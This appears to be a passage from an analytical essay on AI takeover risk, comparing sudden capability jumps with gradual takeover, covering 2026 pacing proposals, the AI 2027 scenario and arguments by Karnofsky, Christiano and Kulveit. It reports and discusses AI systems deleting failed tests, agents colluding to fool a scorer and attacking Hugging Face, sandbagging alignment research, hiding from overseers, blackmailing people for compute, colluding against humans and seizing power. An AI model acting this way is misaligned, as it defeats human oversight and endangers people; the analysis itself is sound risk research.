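This is good evidence against the idea that each new generation of AI makes earlier lessons useless, but weaker evidence about AIs' goals. GPT-1 could barely follow an instruction, so some of the improvement comes from greater ability. The company could also see the faults it fixed, and none of the models could stop it.

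The record on cheating is more mixed. Yudkowsky told Shlegeris in 2025 that alignment techniques were already failing, because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet sometimes deleted tests its code had failed instead of fixing the code. Shlegeris replied that such cheating seemed to have declined even as models became more capable. He thought that if careful researchers found techniques that worked up to the point where AI could replace AI researchers, those techniques would probably keep working through another tenfold increase in effective compute, but he expected real companies to be much more reckless.

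A year later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to fool an automated scorer. Progress against simple cheating by single agents had not prevented elaborate cheating by groups. The two companies may have used different techniques, so the incident doesn't show that one particular remedy failed as models improved.

Shlegeris had said he would start to expect unpleasant surprises at every new level of ability if strange behaviour kept appearing in stronger models and researchers could not find it in weaker ones, even when they knew what to look for. The incident at OpenAI doesn't clearly meet that test, because milder forms of the same behaviour had appeared earlier in training.

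Nothing in this record shows alignment collapsing as abilities spread. Supporters of Soares's argument can answer that the sharp left turn hasn't started. That may be true, but then the good behaviour of current models isn't evidence against the argument. Barnett and colleagues complain that such a theory can explain any evidence after the fact. A commenter replied that a logical argument about future systems can be sound before there is anything to observe. It can, but it is hard to be nearly certain of the conclusion without observations.

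### Whether people would waste the time

Yudkowsky told Shlegeris that researchers will be helped only by what they actually discover in weaker models, not by what they could have discovered. He doubted that AI companies would succeed even with two extra years, and thought the real society was nothing like one that carefully looked for every problem before going further.

Christiano shares much of this worry. In 2019 he thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to a challenge of this size, and the response to COVID-19 lowered his confidence. He also thinks AI might go from having a large effect on the world to transforming it beyond recognition in only years, or possibly months. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mostly about what people can learn, and he is much more hopeful about that than about whether they will do what is necessary.

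A short period with a lot of safety research can be more useful than a long one with little. If 5% of AI research is about safety, five years of it include as much safety work as the whole field could do in three months. If the share is 30%, two years include more than twice as much. The timing also matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of such weak models would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks the current models are an almost endless source of insight, and that one or two extra years before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

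MacAskill has leaned towards thinking that faster progress in the near term is mildly good. If AI gets better at research while chips are still scarce, the shortage would slow the intelligence explosion when time matters most. He says he often changes his mind about this.

### How much of the risk comes from a jump

A sudden jump can be unnecessary for catastrophe and still account for much of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jump has a probability of 15%, that catastrophe is 60% likely if it happens, and that catastrophe is 10% likely if it doesn't:

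0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.09 + 0.085 = 0.175

The total risk is 17.5%, and slightly more than half of it, nine percentage points, comes from the jump. If people could rule the jump out, the risk would fall by only 7.5 points, to 10%, because a world without a jump still faces the risks of gradual progress.

Other numbers, also invented, give very different results.

| Chance of a jump | Catastrophe with a jump | Catastrophe without one | Total risk | Share from the jump |
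|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% | 10% | 17.5% | 51% |
| 5% | 60% | 10% | 12.5% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 10% | 35% | 86% |
| 15% | 60% | 2% | 10.7% | 84% |
| 15% | 90% | 80% | 81.5% | 17% |

Two people can agree about how likely a jump is and still disagree about whether it matters. Someone who accepts the fourth row thinks gradual progress is fairly safe. Proof that a jump was impossible would cut their estimate from 10.7% to 2%, which to them would seem to remove most of the case for doom. For someone who accepts the last row, the same proof would only cut the estimate from 81.5% to 80%.

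The share of the risk that comes from a jump depends on how much more dangerous a jump is than gradual progress. One researcher in the exchange about the dragons thought takeover would be about a third as likely if people first had three years with nearly human-level AI. If catastrophe is three times as likely with a jump, and the probability of a jump is 15%, then a jump accounts for about 35% of the risk.

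Using time well can therefore be as valuable as preventing a jump. In the first row, halving the danger of gradual progress would cut the total risk to about 13.3%, compared with about 13.8% from halving the chance of a jump.

### Proposals to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* has 1,224 signatories. They included senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories warned that if AI automates AI research, capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and there are no good tools for slowing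 down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants society to use the extra time to "harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, one person responding to the letter calls its list of uses "a little vague" and asks for much better interpretability. In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws proposed a condition instead of a fixed delay, calling on companies to agree on a pace until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities.

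Amodei made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He still opposes a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he wants legislation to limit how fast AI can improve itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the main rule. A company that trains a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

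Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed its next model by six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. If AI is six generations away from being able to take over, six such waits would delay that point by only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each one. By the same calculation, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower end of what Amodei hopes for.

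But research would continue during the wait, because a company could keep using its previous AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a takeoff model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In their test, 14-day waits delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and 60-day waits by 126. These figures depend on the takeoff model, but the delays are short because a company loses little by using its previous AI model, which is usually only slightly worse.

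Some proposals are stricter. The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies do AI research only with AIs trained at least nine months earlier. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes banning all internal use of a substantially more capable model, except for safety testing, for an initial ten days that might later be extended to 90. One reason for a longer ban is that some problems, such as those involving groups of agents or very long tasks, take longer to find.

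Amodei's rule would let a company use its new model for alignment research while it waits. The best model would then work on alignment first, which could help with the weakness in MacAskill's chain, that AI speeds up capabilities as well as alignment. But the company would be relying on a model it had only just begun to test.

### The pace a waiting period assumes

A wait of 60 to 90 days makes sense if dangerous gains arrive over months, through a series of new models. METR's estimate that the longest tasks models can do double in length every four months fits this assumption. At that rate, task length grows by about 40% in 60 days. A new model would be noticeably better than the one it replaces, but probably similar enough for earlier safety research to be useful.

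The wait lengthens each cycle without reducing the gain from it. This makes it more like the late neutrons in the Chicago reactor than the control rod Amodei compares it to, which slows a nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons. In the simple model of a software explosion with r = 2, ten doublings take about ten months. They would take about 30 months if each doubling needed a new model and all research stopped for 60 days each time. The wait would delay progress much less if the gains came from better tools or methods that could be added to an old model.

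A rule against using a model for AI research would do almost nothing about a jump in capability within a single run. Sable makes its leap while working on maths problems, which Galvanic could still have set under such a rule. If a model can already take over when its training ends, it is too late to restrict what its developers use it for.

Even at the pace the proposal assumes, someone has to find the problem before the wait ends and be willing to act on it. OpenAI had 60 days between its agents' first messages to one another and the start of the break-in at Hugging Face, but failed to prevent the attack.

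## How a takeover could succeed without a sudden jump

An AI that fools its testers still controls nothing, because it runs on other people's computers and depends on people for electricity, repairs and spare parts. Any argument that AI could take over has to explain how a capable, misaligned system gets from there to a position where people can't take their power back. In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, Sable does this through concealment and a disease, after its abilities jump in a single night. Other writers have described takeovers that don't require a sudden jump.

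### What an AI would need

To take over, an AI would need computing power that its opponents couldn't switch off, or wouldn't want to. It would need money, and either people or robots to act in the physical world. If it meant to outlive humanity, it would also need machines to run mines, power stations and chip factories. Anyone who wanted to stop it, whether an army or another AI, would have to be too weak to do so.

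Extra time helps both sides with all of this.

| What the AI needs | How time could help the AI | How time could help people |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Companies build more data centres and run more copies | Owners improve security and keep better track of what their chips are doing |
| Money | Customers pay for its work | Banks learn to spot accounts that an AI controls |
| Human help or robots | People get used to taking instructions from AI, and factories make more robots | Police learn how AIs recruit people |
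| Survival without people | Robots take over more of the supply chain | Governments can keep manual controls and people who know how to use them |
| No effective opponent | Armies come to rely on AI, and AIs can make deals with one another | Researchers can align other AIs and use them for defence |

Extra time helps an AI most with becoming able to survive without people, because a robot economy would take a long time to build. The delay is most harmful if the AI has to stay hidden, since the risk of discovery adds up. An AI with a 2% chance of giving itself away each month has only about a 30% chance of staying hidden for five years. A takeover could still succeed after the AI gives itself away if people see the evidence and carry on anyway, or find it too late to act on it.

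### The committee vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each of its AIs to help build the next. In March 2027 it has an AI that can replace the best human programmers. By August its AI can replace the best AI researchers, and by December its AI is much better than any person at every mental task. These nine months of progress are very fast but not overnight, and people inside the company watch it happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the progress they describe in a year could plausibly take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

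In the scenario, people lose control through a series of decisions. Agent-2 to Agent-5 are OpenBrain's successive AIs, and the dates come from the worse of the scenario's two endings.

| Date | What the AIs do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped | OpenBrain keeps it in-house and uses it for research |
| April 2027 | Agent-3 has become either more honest or better at lying | OpenBrain uses it to help align its successor |
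| September 2027 | Agent-4 secretly sabotages some alignment research | Researchers notice signs of this and write a memo |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 keeps working | After a leak, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to go on using it |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 | OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more freedom, and the US rejects a Chinese offer to pause |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 becomes an adviser to senior officials | People have their last plausible chance to keep control |
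| 2028 | Agent-5 directs new robot factories | The US and China bring AI into their armed forces |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs agree to design a joint successor, Consensus-1 | Both governments accept it as a peace deal |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills humanity with biological weapons | |

In *AI 2027*, nobody dies until two and a half years after people lose control. Agent-5 could attempt a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still shut it down, so it makes itself useful instead. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, calls it "a boring story" in his *Book Review* and prefers it to the story of Sable partly for that reason.

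In the scenario, the takeover can succeed without an overnight jump because OpenBrain is in a race and has no proof that Agent-4 is dangerous. Its researchers do find warning signs. When they add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been putting effort into doing them badly. Probes of its internal workings also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover a lot. But the probes sometimes give false alarms, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so the committee votes to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain would have stopped using it if two members had voted differently, and the scenario's other ending, in which people stay in control, starts from the same decision.

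Collier thinks this makes *AI 2027* very different from the Sable story. In *AI 2027*, humanity fails for "plausible, conditional, human reasons", and somebody else in the same position could have succeeded. A story whose outcome depends on two votes is good support for the claim that catastrophe is possible, but it can't show that catastrophe is nearly certain. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't use it to argue that.

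The researchers lack proof partly because the scenario assumes that from March 2027, OpenBrain's AIs, like Sable, think in vectors that people can't read. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the AIs still reasoned in mostly honest English, people would notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be more optimistic.

In the scenario, the new factories are making a million robots a month at the end of 2028. If production then doubled every year, they would make only about 30 million more by mid-2030, a small workforce compared with the world's roughly five billion people of working age. The scenario assumes faster growth, partly because the robot factories can trade with the human economy. But Consensus-1 could also wait, since people trust it more with every week that passes without incident. Even if production only doubled every year, its factories would have made five billion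 robots by early 2037.

The dates in the story were not meant as a firm forecast. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that he and his colleagues wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, although each added detail makes a story less likely to come true. When they published it, the median dates for AGI within Kokotajlo and Lifland's team ranged from 2028 to 2035.

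### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs could overpower humanity without being smarter than people, as long as there were many of them and they worked together. He made the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes.

He assumes that it takes 10^30 operations to train the first human-level AI and 10^14 operations a second to run one copy. Whoever trained it could use the same amount of computing power to run it for:

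10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years

That is enough to run 317 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. Because a copy can work all 168 hours of the week, together they would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion people with 40-hour weeks.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumed costs. If each copy took a hundred times as much computing power to run, the same budget would pay for only about three million copies. But AIs that earn money can buy more chips, so a small population can still become large over time. If the number of copies doubled every year, 317 million would become five billion in about four years, and three million would reach that number in about eleven.

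Karnofsky compares the AIs to people before a revolution, who mostly avoid isolated, hopeless attacks and wait until they can act together. In the meantime the AIs would look for what he calls a headquarters, a place where they could run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. They might persuade, pay or blackmail people to rent the buildings, so that the site looked like an ordinary business. Or they might stay on a company's servers and fake their assigned work. Once the AIs rose up, people could switch off the ones in their own offices and factories, but would then have to fight without them.

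Karnofsky thinks the situation could be even more dangerous in some ways if people deliberately ran very few human-level AIs. Most of the world's computers would then be available for a single escaped AI to rent, and it would have few competitors.

This argument relies on coordination among AIs, instead of the jump in capability that Sable's relies on. Karnofsky assumes here, without arguing for it, that AIs would coordinate against people, so that he can ask who would win. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that AIs can organise themselves without being told to, but those agents all belonged to one company and seldom tried to hide. A years-long conspiracy among the AIs of rival companies would be much harder to keep secret.

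### Dependence on machines that fail together

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways AI could go wrong, which he expects to occur together. He offers them in place of the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

In one scenario, people get what they can measure. Trial and error works well for reducing reported crime, but reducing actual crime is harder because nobody can count every offense. AI makes measurable targets much easier to hit, so police forces end up suppressing complaints and companies profit by manipulating customers. For a while, people notice and choose better targets. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to fix without AI, which again has to aim at something measurable. People do get richer for some time, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have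 gone wrong.

The other failure comes from systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training so that people would use it, and then make itself useful and look harmless. Occasionally one might misbehave, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears, and people would deal with it. But they would also keep automating, until they could no longer recover if a large part of the automation failed at once.

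At that point the systems no longer have a reason to behave well, because they had done so only while people could punish them. A war or a cyberattack might set off the first few failures, which then cause others. The systems wouldn't need to plan this together, because they would all have the same reason to stop cooperating at about the same time.

Failures with a shared cause are far more dangerous than independent ones. Imagine a country that relies on 100 automated systems and has enough trained staff to run any ten by hand. If each system has an independent 2% chance of failing in a given month, the chance that more than ten fail together is less than one in 100,000. If the systems share a single cause of failure, so that either all of them fail or none do, that chance is 2%.

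Christiano calls fast takeoff a key risk factor, but says he is scared even if people have several years. If takeoff were much faster, he thinks the same basic problems would arise inside a laboratory instead of across the world. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he says he could remove almost any one of the factors he lists and some risk would remain.

He is much less sure how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He finds it very plausible that training would do this by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would do so almost every time even if people tried hard to prevent it. That is a good reason for concern but is well short of near-certainty. He also points out that if people are good at stopping small accidents early, they may never have a medium-sized one that frightens them into taking more expensive measures.

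### Competition without a conspiracy

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of the future without a sudden jump in AI capability, even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

According to this argument, economies and governments serve people as well as they do because people vote and choose what to buy, and also because people are indispensable. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A state that lives off oil instead of taxes has less need to consider what its citizens think. If AI did most of the work everywhere, every government could be in that position.

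Competition would push people out of decision-making, because a company whose managers check every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. If companies run by people grew by 3% a year and companies run by AI grew by 8%, and the two groups started out equal, the companies run by people would have about 19% of the business after thirty years and 9% after fifty. They would never have shrunk or had anything taken from them. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever while they lose their influence. It becomes *absolute* if people can no longer get what they need to live, perhaps because AI businesses can pay more for land and energy.

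Attempts to repair one part of society could weaken another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, those people would rely on a government that no longer needed them. The early signs could also be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues present a model in which wages rise as automation begins and collapse only shortly before it is complete.

Every AI in this account might do exactly what its owner asks. Most of the objections to instrumental convergence therefore don't apply, because the argument doesn't depend on AIs wanting power. The scenario also isn't quite a takeover, because people give their power away. Barnett describes a similar transfer of control and is much less worried by it. Kulveit and colleagues have to show that the outcome would be both terrible and very hard to reverse, even though people would have decades to object.

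### Resistance and slow adoption

Many people would probably object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with every feedback loop making matters worse. Jedlička expects other feedback loops to slow the process, as people form movements, strike or demand new laws. The expectation of powerful AI could also cause upheaval before the AI exists, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail because customers rush to withdraw their money.

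Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't, and they think AI could help a government predict and stop protests before they had any effect. Their argument is more convincing late in the process than early on, when soldiers are still human and strikes still do damage. The proposals to slow AI development in 2026 are early resistance of the kind Jedlička expects. But resistance might lead to war between or within countries, and Christiano thinks an unrecoverable failure would be most likely during such a period.

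The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for doubt in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes would do the most harm. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that an AI gets power only if people give it access. People can limit that access, monitor what the AI does and build in ways to stop it, even if they haven't solved alignment. An AI will also usually have to perform well on less important tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones.

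If they are right, the timetable is far too short in *AI 2027* and in any scenario where generals hand over their weapons to AI within a year. But less careful organisations matter too. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an update and spent hours posting abuse. X briefly took it down, then restored it, and people went on asking it to check facts. This shows that a company can release an unreliable system to millions of people and keep most of them as users. It is only weak evidence about high-stakes uses, because asking a chatbot a question is much less risky than letting it run a power grid.

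Slow adoption would also delay dependence but might not prevent it. An AI that behaved well for twenty years, either from patience or because misbehaving wasn't yet worthwhile, would pass the tests that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Their strongest point against this is that people would spend those years learning to control it.

### Slow experiments

Collier's biologists doubted that anyone could engineer Sable's disease without many rounds of experiments. Any AI that needs new technology to win may face the same problem. Collier adds that there may not be enough data, and that simulations may not be accurate enough to replace laboratory work. She thinks similar limits apply to persuading people and predicting what they will do.

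According to Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond that a superintelligence would get everything it could out of existing data, design its technology to work despite any remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus agrees that this could save a lot of time, but doubts it would make inventions such as microscopic self-copying factories easy, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman.

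The objection is strongest against a takeover that has to be quick. If a weapon takes 100 rounds of experiments, each lasting three weeks and depending on the one before, developing it takes almost six years however clever the AI is, which rules out a victory within days. But an AI that already runs medical research for a government could do much of that work openly over those years. In Christiano's scenario, and in Kulveit and colleagues', people could lose control without any new weapon.

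### Rival AIs

Kraus also doubts that one AI could defeat everybody else. By the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of other highly capable AIs, and billions of people, with reasons to stop any single system from taking over. This is more likely in a slow takeoff, because competitors have time to catch up.

Karnofsky answers that a balance of power protects people only if some of the powerful parties are on their side. If AIs in general have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate with each other, the outcome depends on the total strength of AIs compared with people. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect the AIs to collude, since they don't think people know how to align any AI. Kraus replies that alignment may be easier than they believe, and that it might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

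*AI 2027* describes such a deal between American and Chinese AIs, which want different things but would both rather share the world than fight over it. They don't trust each other, so they design a successor that will keep to their agreement, and let it replace them both. According to *AI 2027*, AIs could make this kind of treaty only after working out how to align a superintelligence. They would also have to keep the solution from people, who could otherwise use it to build a superintelligence that was on their side.

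A deal also has to be better for each AI than its alternatives, which include siding with people. While people still own the power stations and most of the chips, they have a lot to offer an AI that informs on the others. Bargaining also gets more complicated as the number of parties grows. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* opens with a four-way race, and four contenders make six pairs that could come into conflict. Competition among AIs is therefore an obstacle to takeover, but it weakens as people have less to trade. It does not protect against the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, because competition causes that process.

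### Takeover without extinction

People can lose control of the world and survive. Karnofsky counts it as defeat if AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and only killing everyone would be extinction. In the slower half of Christiano's account, civilisation spreads through the stars, with present human values as one weak influence among many. Kulveit and colleagues compare people under absolute disempowerment to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and sheltered by a system they do not understand. They think such disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, but that would be a further step.

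In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris says it isn't clear that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone as part of taking over. He also thinks an AI that is barely able to take over would probably kill more people than a vastly superior one. The weaker AI might have to kill people to get what they have, even if it would prefer not to, while a much stronger one could take it without killing them.

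This complicates the comparison between slow and fast takeoffs. When capabilities rise in small steps, the first AI able to take over will probably be barely able to do so. After a large jump, it could be far stronger than it needs to be. In an invented example, a jump leads to takeover 40% of the time and extinction in a quarter of those cases, while gradual progress leads to takeover 20% of the time and extinction in half of those cases. The risk of extinction is 10% either way, although the jump doubles the risk of takeover.

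Shlegeris's point assumes that the AI would rather not kill people. An AI with no such preference might spare them while it needed their labour and kill them later. That is roughly what happens in *AI 2027*, where Consensus-1 waits until it is overwhelmingly strong and then kills people because they are in the way of its factories. Even so, it scans its victims' brains and stores the copies in case it wants to study or revive them.

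Shlegeris also expects substantial risk from AIs that are not wildly superintelligent, because people might hand control to them, deliberately or not. He thinks the argument that AIs will have badly misaligned goals and conspire against people is stronger for extremely intelligent systems than for barely superhuman ones. A slow takeover by weaker AIs may therefore be more plausible than a reader of the Sable story would expect, but it relies more on people's mistakes and less on the AIs' determination.

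### When speed is a premise

One argument for catastrophe does need things to happen fast. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024), by Grace and two colleagues, starts from the fact that people need time to make choices. AI may change technology and society very rapidly. If events move too fast for people to notice problems, think about them and respond, people are no longer choosing what happens, and the future will probably be bad for them.

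Grace compares this to stopping a car. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels about 42 metres before touching the brake, and better brakes would not shorten that distance. The AIs in this argument don't have to be misaligned, want power or hide anything. The argument would no longer work if events slowed down enough for people to keep up. But the companies in Kulveit and colleagues' account would still have just as much reason to replace their managers, and Karnofsky's AIs could wait longer.

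Several of its steps are open to doubt. Grace and her colleagues point out that AI would probably speed up the detection of problems as well as their arrival, much as an automatic braking system reacts before the driver does. They also question how much civilisation's survival has depended on people deliberately steering it. The last step also needs support, because an aligned AI could make good decisions quickly on people's behalf.

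Even this argument doesn't need a jump, because a steady pace can be too fast. A parliament that needs two years to deal with each serious new problem, and can handle only one at a time, keeps up easily if a problem arrives every five years. But if one arrives every six months, then after five years ten will have arrived and the parliament will have dealt with two, a backlog that was predictable from the first year's figures.
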